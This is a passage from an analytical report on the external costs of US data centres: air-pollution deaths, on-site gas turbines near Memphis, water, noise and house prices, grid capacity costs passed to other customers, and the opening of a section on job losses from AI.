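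In *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (*Environmental Research Letters*, November 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues modelled which US generators produced more electricity because of data centres in 2023. They did most of the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They simulated the hourly output of more than 10,000 generators, including flows of power between regions, and then used a detailed chemical model of the atmosphere to track the pollution.

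They estimated that air pollution from data centre electricity caused about 650 deaths in 2023, 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone. Data centre demand raised average particle levels by only 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms per cubic metre across the affected regions, and by up to about 0.2 in the worst places. It lowered ozone levels in winter and raised them in summer.

Comparing this with other studies requires dividing the deaths by electricity use. Edwards (2026), in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*, reports that data centres accounted for 3.8% of US generation in the MIT study. US plants generated about 4,200 TWh in 2023, so the data centres' share was roughly 160 TWh. Muller does not give a national death count, but dividing $4.59 billion by $10 million per death gives about 460.

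| Estimate | Emission rates | Deaths | TWh | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muller, 2025, particles only | Average | 460 | 251 | 1.8 |
| Muller, 2025, steeper link to deaths | Average | 1,070 | 251 | 4.3 |
| Han and colleagues, 2023, power plants only | Average | 401 | 176 | 2.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023, particles only | Responding plants | 513 | 160 | 3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023, particles and ozone | Responding plants | 650 | 160 | 4.1 |

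The choice of power plants does not explain the whole gap between 1.8 and 4.1, because the studies also differ in year, pollutants and air model. Muller's figure more than doubles when he uses a different study of how particles affect deaths. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval for particle deaths, 469 to 557, is far narrower than the disagreement between the studies.

Comparing two numbers from the same model is a better test of how much the choice of plants matters. MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality* states that the 650 deaths were 5.3% of all deaths from US electricity generation. Data centres used 3.8% of the electricity generated, so each MWh they used caused about 1.4 times as many deaths as the national average. Part of the excess may be due to where data centres are, which Muller's regional averages already capture. Average rates therefore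 probably understate the deaths, but by much less than the table suggests.

The method also affects the estimated cost of the damage. At $10 million per death, Chen and colleagues' result implies about $41 of air pollution damage per MWh, compared with $18 in Muller's paper. Han and colleagues estimate about $35 for power plants. Their estimate of deaths per TWh is only a quarter higher than Muller's, but their damage works out at over $15 million per death, including some non-fatal illness.

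Average emission rates are suitable for dividing last year's emissions among electricity users, because the shares add up to the actual total. Marginal rates are needed to estimate the effect of running more servers or moving work to another state. Neither method is enough to assess a proposed data centre that will run for 20 years, because such a large load also affects which power plants companies build and close. Han and colleagues cite evidence that data centre growth is already delaying coal plant closures in some regions and leading companies to build new gas plants. *Data Center Power Play* (2026), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favours renewable energy, compares several scenarios. It concludes that data centre growth under current policies increases reliance on fossil fuels, while stronger policies could ensure that clean energy supplies the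 data centres.

### Where the harm falls

In the MIT study, Virginia and Texas used the most data centre electricity, but several Midwestern states had much higher death rates from the resulting air pollution. Extra demand in Virginia probably increases the output of older coal and gas plants in the Ohio Valley. Midwestern air also contains a lot of ammonia, which helps the plants' exhaust form particles.

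Accounts differ on which states had the highest death rates. MIT's release lists Iowa, Nevada, South Dakota and Kansas. Edwards names Nebraska and Iowa, followed by Kansas, South Dakota, Missouri and Arkansas. "Nevada" is probably a mistake for "Nebraska", since Chen and colleagues write that the effects are strongest in the Midwest.

Total damage is distributed differently across places from damage per head, because a very small rise in pollution kills more people where more people live. Muller finds the greatest total air pollution damage in large cities. It exceeds $10 million a year in each of Houston, Dallas and San Antonio.

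Han and colleagues estimate that data centres imposed an average health cost of about $47 per US household in 2023. In the worst-affected county, the cost was roughly $330 per household, about seven times the average and about 200 times the cost in the least-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres across the border in Virginia. The distribution of these costs closely matches that of health damage from the power grid as a whole, so data centres mostly add to the burden of places that already have dirty air.

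### How much of the damage comes from AI

Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the 2025 damage to AI. He assumes, based on a 2025 report, that AI uses 15% of data centre electricity, which comes to 38 TWh. In May 2026, Energy Central put the share at 15% to 25% in an article on projections by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Applied to Muller's totals, that range gives 38 to 63 TWh and $3.7 billion to $6.2 billion in damage.

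Other evidence also suggests that 15% is somewhat low. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an estimate of 5 gigawatts for US AI in 2025. Over a full year, that would be 44 TWh, about 17% of Muller's total, and do $4.3 billion of damage. Epoch AI calculates that running all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. At full power all year, they would use 263 TWh, more than half of the 485 TWh that IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives for all the world's data centres in 2025. The chips cannot have used that much, because many arrived during the year and servers spend much of their time idle. But even if they used half, AI's share would be 27%.

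Electricity use by US data centres is rising quickly. Smith and colleagues expect it to reach 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843), with AI servers alone accounting for 55% of the total. At $98 of damage per MWh, those servers would cause about $35 billion of damage a year, excluding damage from the power used to cool them. A cleaner grid or delayed or cancelled projects would reduce this figure. Muller's data include planned sites that would add 210 TWh and $20.8 billion of damage, a third of it from Virginia. According to EPRI, data centres already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity and could use 41% to 59% by 2030.

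Han and colleagues project that health costs, excluding carbon, will be $11.7 billion in 2028 if data centres use 325 TWh and $20.9 billion if they use 580 TWh. In the higher case, the pollution would kill about 1,300 people that year. Both cases imply a cost of about $36 per MWh, so the 464 TWh that Smith and colleagues now expect for 2028 would cost about $17 billion. Han and colleagues warn that their emissions data reflect the rules in force in May 2018. The projection could be too low because EPA has since repealed the power plant standards and some coal plants are staying open longer.

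### Whether clean-power contracts reduce the damage

Many technology companies buy wind, solar or nuclear power under long-term contracts. Some of these contracts add clean power to the grid, for example by funding the restart of a closed reactor, while others only change who can claim existing clean power.

Even a contract that adds clean power may not help the people downwind of the power plants that supply a data centre. Suppose a 100 MW data centre in Virginia pays for a new Texas wind farm that generates as much electricity over the year as the data centre uses. On Muller's average figures, the data centre causes about $65 million of climate damage and $16 million of air pollution damage a year, while the wind farm prevents about $67 million and $11 million. The wind farm offsets the climate damage, but it makes the air cleaner around Texas, and people downwind of the plants supplying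 Virginia breathe as much exhaust as before. For this reason, Han and colleagues give data centres no credit for such contracts in their health estimates.

The pollution a data centre causes also depends on when it uses electricity. A wind farm may produce most of its power on windy nights, while the data centre also draws power on still summer evenings, when grid operators may need their dirtiest plants. A company that buys enough wind power to match its data centre's annual use may therefore still add to pollution on those evenings.

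Using lower-carbon power can also raise the health costs of air pollution. Han and colleagues simulated moving work between one technology company's 13 US data centre locations, assuming that each could use up to 1.5 times its normal energy. When they chose places and times to minimise carbon emissions, emissions fell by 7% but health costs rose by 3%. When they minimised health costs instead, those costs fell by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million, and emissions fell by 1%. An estimate of a company's damage should therefore base the health benefit of its low-carbon power contracts on where and when fossil fuel plants cut their output.

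## Local costs of on-site turbines, water use and noise

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some companies burn gas on site instead. SpaceXAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre, in the Memphis area, with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, a mile south of the Tennessee border. By May 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, comparable to the largest US nuclear reactor. Mississippi treats them as temporary mobile equipment, which exempts them from the emission limits in a power plant permit. The public has no hourly record of their emissions.

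In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure the turbines' nitrogen dioxide pollution. The gas forms when fuel burns and is linked to childhood asthma.

### How the study isolated the turbines

Traffic, other power plants and the weather also affect nitrogen dioxide levels around Memphis. To remove these influences, the researchers took the average level within 5 kilometres of the turbines and subtracted the level 10 to 20 kilometres away, in places with similar land use, traffic and past pollution. They compared each hourly scan in 2026 with scans from the same hour and calendar day in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the difference between the two areas was larger than in the earlier years, by about half the previous normal level near the turbines. The increase in August and September was more than twice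 as large.

To check for nationwide causes, such as unusual weather or a change in how the satellite data were processed, the team compared Southaven with 655 other US urban locations. The typical location hardly changed. On a scale that adjusts for each location's usual variation, Southaven scored 4.63 and no other location scored above 1.82.

As another test, the researchers rotated the satellite images around the turbines so that the wind always blew the same way. When they rotated all three years' images using the 2026 winds, pollution downwind of the turbines was much higher in 2026 than before. The increase almost disappeared when they used the 2024 or 2025 winds, as expected if the extra pollution came from a new source and drifted with the 2026 winds.

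The increase also followed the growth of the turbine fleet, and there was no increase in 2025 after construction had begun but before the turbines arrived. To cause the increase, two nearby gas plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. It is hard to think of another source that fits all of this evidence.

### From pollution to deaths

The satellite data show that the turbines pollute the air, but not how many people die as a result. To estimate deaths, Qiang and colleagues calculated the fleet's total emissions from a list of the turbines, their emission rates and their operating hours, then entered that total into an air quality model. They estimate that the fleet causes 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million in 2019 dollars.

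About 82% of these deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines. Tennessee has 35% of them and states further away have 47%. Only half occur within about 150 kilometres, because the exhaust takes hours to form fine particles. The nitrogen dioxide stays closer. About 116,000 people live in the area where it increases most. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometres away.

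The death estimate is less certain than the satellite result. It nearly doubles, to 8.5 a year, if the researchers use a more recent study of how particles affect the risk of death. It also leaves out:

- childhood asthma and other direct effects of nitrogen dioxide
- ozone that forms from the exhaust
- particles that the turbines emit directly
- carbon dioxide.

Carbon dioxide is probably the costliest omission. The study's emission figures imply that the fleet generates about 5 million megawatt-hours a year. At 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for gas plants, the fleet would release 2 million tonnes a year. At a social cost of carbon of $190 a tonne, those emissions would do about $380 million of damage.

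On-site power is not always dirtier than grid power. The fleet's nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage per megawatt-hour as those from the regional grid. But coal plants on the grid emit more sulphur dioxide and soot, and when the researchers include these pollutants, the fleet and the grid do about the same damage in their main model. Results also depend on the site. Fortune (2026) reports on a study, commissioned by a local environmental group, which estimates that on-site power at one data centre in northern Virginia causes $53 million to $99 million a year in health damage.

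### How time horizons and state borders change the answer

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the turbines at Southaven have it. The rest generate 78% of the fleet's electricity but emit 98% of its nitrogen oxides, and fitting SCR to them would prevent about 88% of the deaths.

Whether SCR is worth its cost depends on how many years and whose deaths the analyst counts. Qiang and colleagues' figures for new turbines, at a discount rate of 7%, give these results:

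| Years counted | Where the damage counts | Damage avoided per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All states | $0.18 |
| 2 | All states | $0.33 to $0.34 |
| 30 | All states | $1.49 to $1.62 |
| 1 | Mississippi only | about $0.03 |
| 30 | Mississippi only | $0.27 to $0.29 |

Most of the cost of selective catalytic reduction (SCR) comes at the start, so its benefits take nine or ten years to cover it. Mississippi requires temporary turbines to have a planned stay of less than 12 months, and the federal category allows up to 24. SCR will therefore fail any appraisal that covers only one stay, and it will fail again at the next site. Yet the company that leases out the Southaven turbines spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. South Australia installed nine similar turbines for emergencies in 2017, and by 2022 they had moved to two other power stations under 25-year leases.

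The horizon should be the life of the equipment if the turbines keep running near people. A turbine that later stands idle or moves to a remote site would avoid less damage than the 30-year figures include. Leaking ammonia, which also forms particles, could lower the ratio to between 1.20 and 1.47. Without the leaks, a 3% discount rate would raise it to more than 2.

Adding SCR to the existing turbines at Southaven would avoid damage worth less than 8% of its cost during their remaining time there. Installing it before a turbine enters service requires about 20% less capital and provides more years of benefit.

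Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) looks like a bad investment even over 30 years if only Mississippi's residents are counted, because the state would bear the cost while most of the benefit went elsewhere. A federal rule could correct this, but EPA's January 2026 turbine rule sets weaker limits for temporary turbines. EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on health benefits for that rule.

### Putting a value on water

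Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or utility, and consumption is the part it does not return locally. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, uses consumption because it is more closely linked to local scarcity. It reports that Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 million cubic metres of drinking water in 2024.

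Research on data centre water use has mostly measured volume. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) argues that the cost depends instead on where and when the water is used, and on whether the data centre or a power plant elsewhere consumes it. Economists would value each litre at what it would have been worth to someone else in its next-best use.

A water bill is a poor guide to the external cost of water use, because utilities usually set tariffs to cover pipes, pumps and treatment. Suppose a tariff of $1 per cubic metre covers exactly these costs. In a dry summer, farmers downstream lose $0.40 worth of crops for each cubic metre missing from the river, but in winter they lose nothing because the river has plenty to spare. A data centre that consumes 600,000 cubic metres in summer and 400,000 in winter then imposes an external cost of $240,000 a year. Multiplying its total consumption by the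 tariff would instead give $1 million, which is the cost of supplying the water and which the company has already paid.

All the water the Council Bluffs site consumed in 2024 would be worth about $2 million at 40 cents per cubic metre. Saving water can cost more than the water is worth, because cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity. If saving a cubic metre took an extra 50 kilowatt-hours, that electricity would do about $4.90 of damage at Muller's national average.

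In some towns, the capacity of pipes and treatment plants is scarcer than water. A utility has to build enough capacity for the hottest days, when data centres need the most cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reviewed 17 water projects and found that capacity costs $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day. It estimates that the new capacity US data centres will need from 2024 to 2030 is worth around $10 billion. A site that needs two million gallons on its peak day would require capacity worth $20 million to $80 million, even if it used far less on most days. The external cost is the part of that sum that the company's fees don't cover.

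In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) compared ten US sites and found water burdens ranging from 0.2% to 134% of the host utility's capacity. With so wide a range, a national average would be a poor measure of the strain on the most affected town.

### What house prices reveal about noise

Cooling fans and generators can make a constant hum. The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) notes that a Virginia legislative review found persistent noise problems at some sites near homes. Economists infer the cost of this noise from the prices of nearby homes, which also reflect traffic, ugly views and worries about pollution.

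The main difficulty in estimating how data centres affect home prices is selection, because companies choose places with good infrastructure and growing economies. Pro Builder's *Data Centers Have a Mixed Impact on the Housing Market* cites National Association of Realtors figures that put the median home price at $431,750 in counties with ten or more data centres and $174,500 in counties with none, but data centres did not cause the whole difference.

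George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) describes a study of homes sold in northern Virginia in 2023. Homes closer to data centres tended to sell for more, which one of the researchers attributed partly to local amenities. According to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*, the researchers adjusted for the airport and other industrial sites, and concluded that noise has no systemic effect on house values. That conclusion is too strong, because one year of sales cannot show what the same homes would have sold for without the data centres, and many of the data centres are beside highways or under flight paths, where few people would notice the hum.

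Bisnow also describes a study that a data centre developer commissioned in Indiana. Homes near four large data centres rose in value by 42%, compared with 41% in the surrounding areas. But a large gain near one site raised the average, and in the other three counties, nearby homes gained less than the county average.

Two studies deal with selection more carefully and still find that prices rise. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places where companies built data centres with places where they announced projects and then cancelled them. It finds that home prices rose by 2% to 5%. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) combines older features of each county, such as terrain that made long-distance fibre cheap to lay, with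 the industry's growth abroad to predict where data centres will grow. It finds lasting increases in house prices and in withdrawals from public water supplies.

These two studies cover whole counties or labour markets, so they mostly capture how extra jobs and income affect housing demand. That is a pecuniary effect, which helps owners and hurts renters and buyers. A county's prices can rise by 3% while homes beside the data centre lose value.

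Comparing homes at different distances or at different times is a better way to estimate the cost of living near a data centre. In *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, Liu (2026) compares properties in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a data centre with others 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect on prices is close to zero, but mid-size and large purpose-built sites lower them by 1.3% to 1.8%. Rents near these sites fall by a similar amount. Tenants have little reason to care about a home's future resale value, so the fall in rents suggests that people already experience a nuisance.

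Schlauch and Greenhill (2026), in *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values*, find larger losses. They compare homes near newly announced large data centres with similar homes near sites announced later, so both groups are in places that companies chose. Over five years, prices fall by an average of 3% within 3 miles and 7.2% within 1 mile. This is the strongest evidence so far on large sites, but for recent projects almost all of the fall comes at the announcement, before there is any fan noise. It therefore reflects the harm buyers expect, which may be more or less than the harm that occurs.

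Schlauch and Greenhill put the national loss at $20.6 billion. This is a one-time fall in wealth that reflects many years of expected nuisance, so an analyst should not add it directly to a yearly figure such as Muller's $4.6 billion for air pollution. At a 4% discount rate, it is equivalent to about $0.8 billion a year.

The loss from a new site depends heavily on how many people live nearby. Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* reports that the typical large data centre opening in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. If homes cost $300,000 each and those within a mile lose 7.2% of their value, the total loss is about $2.2 million at the 2026 density and $7.9 million at the 2017 density. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, also find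 that planned sites are in sparsely populated areas, and that data centres show no general tendency to be in poorer or less white communities. The population around the Southaven turbines is therefore not typical.

### Land

The land a data centre occupies is mostly a private cost, because the company has to outbid other users. GlobeSt (2026) reports that a data centre developer paid $31 million for a tract in northern Virginia with rights to build 250 homes, or $124,000 per home. The payment compensated the seller for giving up the chance to sell to a housebuilder.

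The sale price leaves out the land's value to people who did not own it. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that building on large rural sites can reduce recreation and the benefits of green space for air quality and climate. But if the alternative to the data centre was 250 houses, much of the green space would have disappeared anyway.

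## Grid costs and other customers' electricity bills

A new data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in three ways. It can push up the wholesale price of energy, push up the price of capacity (what power plants earn for promising to be available when demand peaks), or require new lines and plants whose cost the utility spreads over all its customers. The extra money customers pay through higher energy and capacity prices goes mostly to the owners of existing power plants, so it is mostly a transfer. New lines and plants use up real resources, and their cost is external to the extent that the data centre does not pay it.

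### Energy prices

In most US wholesale markets, every plant running at a given time and place earns the same price, set by the most expensive plant needed. Suppose a grid sells 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour at $40 each. A data centre adds 50 MWh of demand, which only a plant with costs of $45 per MWh can supply, so the price rises to $45. The data centre's payment covers the cost of the extra plant. The other customers pay $5,000 more an hour, all of which goes to plants that were already running. The only external cost is the extra plant's pollution, which belongs under air and climate damage.

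The loss from people using less power when prices rise is tiny. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites research suggesting that a 10% price rise cuts use by about 1% in the short run. For a household with a yearly bill of $1,500, the loss from that cut in use would be about 75 cents a year.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced Texas data centre projects that would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, household power costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which adds about $16 to the monthly bill of a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and are mostly a transfer. The other 32% pays for new transmission, which is a real cost. The increase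 ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses.

Building only a quarter of the planned capacity would still cause about 60% of the wholesale increase, so cancelled projects may lower bills less than expected. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centres, less power has to cross congested lines, and the increase in household costs falls to 0.92 cents.

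### Capacity prices

The best evidence on capacity comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale markets for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally three years ahead, to meet its forecast of peak demand. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) records that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and has stayed above $300 since.

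PJM's independent market monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, recalculated each auction with data centre demand taken out of the forecast. The difference is its estimate of what data centres added:

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Added by data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
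| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the four-year total at $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges. The data centre demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7.9 to 21.5 gigawatts, but the figures in the last column fall because a price cap applied from the second auction on. Without the cap, data centres would have added $14.2 billion to charges in the second auction instead of $7.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025).

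These estimates show only what the same auction would have cost with less demand and everything else unchanged. Without data centres, some old plants might have closed and ordinary demand would still have grown, so prices would probably have risen somewhat anyway. PJM (2026) also notes that the $16.4 billion is not the total that customers pay, since some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

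Others blame the auction itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres and energy. Their estimate and the monitor's could both be right, because a shortage can have two causes, and removing either might have prevented much of the same cost. The two figures therefore can't be added together or treated as shares of one total.

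Very little of the money has paid for new power plants. In one recent auction, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*, PJM bought about 350 megawatts of new capacity and 425 megawatts of upgrades, out of 134,000 megawatts in total. At $330 per megawatt-day, those 775 megawatts earn about $93 million a year, while total charges exceed $16 billion. Some of the remaining money may keep open old plants that would otherwise have closed, which has a real cost, but most of it is extra income for plants that would have run anyway. New Jersey's investigators blame the shortage of new capacity on uncertainty about data centre growth and about PJM's own rules. The $29.4 billion is therefore a very poor measure of external cost, though it is a fair measure of how much money the auctions moved from customers to generators.

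In the first half of 2026, data centres' effect on capacity prices accounted for $11.11 of the total wholesale cost of $114.50 per MWh. A home that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $110 more a year if its supplier passed on the full amount. But the total wholesale cost had risen by $38 per MWh in a year, mostly because of energy prices. Data centres may have raised those too, and Utility Dive (2026) notes that the monitor's $11.11 figure leaves out that effect.

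### A $1 billion upgrade for one customer

Regulated utilities recover the cost of lines and substations, plus a return for investors, through the rates they charge. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment that only one data centre needs, and recovers the money in equal payments over 20 years at 8% interest. That comes to $102 million a year. The data centre uses a tenth of the utility's power, and two million other customers use the rest.

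If the utility spreads the cost by electricity use, the data centre pays $10 million a year and other customers pay $92 million, or about $46 each. This can also lead to waste. If the connection is worth $600 million to the company, it will ask for it even though the total cost is $1 billion, because its share of the cost has a present value of only $100 million.

Suppose instead that the data centre signs a contract to pay the whole $102 million a year while it operates, and at least 85% of that for the first 12 years even if it closes. These terms resemble Ohio's. If it closes after five years, $872 million of the debt is still outstanding, because the early payments are mostly interest. The contract covers $451 million of this and leaves $421 million to the other customers. In present value at the start, the other customers pay:

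| Terms | Data centre stays 20 years | Data centre closes after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost spread over all customers | $900 million | $959 million |
| Data centre pays only while open | $0 | $593 million |
| 85% minimum for 12 years | $0 | $287 million |
| Exit fee equal to the unpaid debt | $0 | $0 |

The last two rows apply only if the company can pay. A developer may set up a separate company for each site, with few assets beyond the building, so utilities need a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company. Any loss from a default is smaller if another customer moves in and takes over the payments.

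A stranded asset is equipment that stops being needed before its owner has recovered its cost. A utility can also end up with one if it builds a power plant for demand that never appears. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that regulators must then decide whether the unrecovered cost stays in customers' rates and which customers pay it. An analyst who counts the unrecovered cost as an external cost should not also count the equipment's fall in value, because they are the same loss.

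The risk that planned data centres will not be built is substantial. Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026). PJM's customers are already paying for data centres that may never open. Utility Dive reported in January 2026 that data centres added $6.5 billion to the cost of the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion of it from sites not yet built. If those sites never open, most of that money will still be a transfer to generators, but customers will have received nothing for it.

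### Why growth has also lowered bills

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much power it sells. Suppose its fixed costs are $500 million a year and it sells 10 million MWh, so its fixed cost is $50 per MWh. A data centre then buys another 1 million MWh. If the existing plants and lines can serve it, the fixed cost per MWh falls to about $45. If the utility needs new equipment that costs $100 million a year, the figure rises to about $55. Other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $50 million a year.

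Until 2024, the first case seems to have been more common. According to the American Public Power Association, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that real electricity prices fell where demand grew most and generally rose where demand shrank. This could partly be because companies choose to build where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap.

Watten and colleagues tried to remove that bias. They needed something that influenced where data centres were built but had no other effect on power prices, so they chose the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan had assigned to each state. They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowers average household rates by about 0.4%, and that capacity growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered them by about 6%.

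That is a surprisingly large effect, and there are reasons to be cautious. Highway length predicts data centre growth only weakly. The study's test allows for this, but no such test helps if highways also affected power prices in other ways, for example by shaping where industry grew. The study controls for population and economic output, but that may not be enough. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. A Georgia Tech paper described in the consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) instead found a small average increase in rates after the first data centre arrived in a county.

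The finding that rates fell is compatible with the monitor's estimates. The data in both national studies end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. Spare capacity had also become scarce by then, and Watten and colleagues warn that scarcity could reverse their result. Customers also pay for power plants differently in PJM. A traditional regulated utility charges for what its plants cost, so an expensive new plant raises rates only by its own cost, but in PJM's auction a small shortage raises the price of nearly all capacity, old and new. E3 notes that the Berkeley result did not hold in the PJM region even before 2025. Wiser (2025) summed up the Berkeley work with the words "it could go either way" in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*.

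### A less reliable supply

PJM has not secured enough capacity despite higher prices. Its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* shows capacity 14.4% above expected peak demand, below the 20% target meant to limit shortages to about one day in ten years. The shortfall was 6.5 gigawatts, and it was about 6.8 gigawatts in the next auction.

Blackouts are a real cost, and they are an external cost when they affect customers who did not cause the shortage. To estimate this cost, economists multiply the electricity that customers go without by the value of lost load, which is what each undelivered MWh would have been worth to them. Zhou and colleagues test values from $10,000 to $50,000 per MWh. At those values, one extra four-hour outage of 2,000 megawatts every ten years would have an expected cost of $8 million to $40 million a year.

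A data centre that agrees to switch off before other customers bears this cost itself, unless it runs diesel generators that pollute its neighbours' air. Location can make the problem far worse. In the Texas model, adding 5 gigawatts of load near Houston without new infrastructure leaves 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, compared with 18,700 gigawatt-hours when the same load is added at Childress, a small town served by congested power lines.

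### Who pays under the rules of late 2026

State regulators decide how utilities divide their costs among retail customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets and interstate transmission. Minimum-payment terms such as Ohio's are a state remedy that mainly addresses the third route. Even if a data centre pays for every line it needs, it can still raise energy and capacity prices for other customers.

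The way regulators divide transmission costs can also weaken the protection. Texas bases the charges on demand at peak times, so a data centre that cuts its use at those times can avoid much of its share. If data centres paid none of these charges, Zhou and colleagues' estimate of the household increase would rise from 1.64 to 1.87 cents.

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of the PJM states agreed on principles under which states would allocate the cost of new capacity to data centres. In March, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a pledge at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because all customers buy capacity in the same auction. The July auction supports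 him, as data centres still added $6.3 billion to its cost.

FERC has extended the price cap to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, as PJM told Ohio legislators. The cap limits the transfer to generators, but the lower price also gives investors less reason to build. PJM therefore asked FERC in August to approve a separate "backstop" auction to fill the shortfall. PJM says the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

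Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) objects that under PJM's approach, other customers would bear the risk if a data centre or its matching power plant was never built. Monitoring Analytics would take new data centres out of the main auction. Each would have to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant, either directly or through a separate auction, or accept being cut off when power is short. If the data centre closed early, the two parties to the contract would bear the loss. This would protect other customers much better than a pledge, though data centres might have to wait for new plants.

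PJM had not adopted this plan by late November. That month, consumer advocates from several states and the monitor asked it to postpone the next main auction, due in December, until it removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*.

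## Which part of job losses is external and what it is worth

When AI lowers a worker's pay, as in the earlier translator example, clients save most of what the worker loses. Economists therefore normally treat the loss as a pecuniary effect and don't count it as an external cost, just as they would if the competition came from a cheaper foreign supplier.

This reasoning assumes that a wage measures what the worker's time is worth elsewhere, and that workers can support themselves while they look for new work. Neither assumption is reliable. Where they fail, firms may automate more, or sooner, than is good for society, and part of what workers lose is a real cost.

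### When the firm saves more than society does

Suppose a firm pays $40 for an hour of work that software could do for $36. Switching saves the firm $4, but the effect on everyone else depends on what the worker does next. The table assumes a 30% tax on wages and, for simplicity, no tax on software.

| What the worker does next | Firm | Worker | Government | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
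| Takes another job worth $40 an hour | +$4 | $0 | $0 | +$4 |
| Takes a job worth $30 an hour | +$4 | −$7 | −$3 | −$6 |
| Stops working and values the free time at $28 | +$4 | $0 | −$12 | −$8 |

A firm that pays $40 for an hour of labour saves $4 by replacing it with software that costs $36. If the displaced worker can only find a job paying $30 an hour, the old job paid a premium of $10, and the economy spends $36 to free an hour of labour worth $30. If the worker stops working instead, the gap comes from tax. The government was taking $12 of the $40, and the worker values an hour of free time at only $28, so the economy spends $36 to free an hour worth $28.

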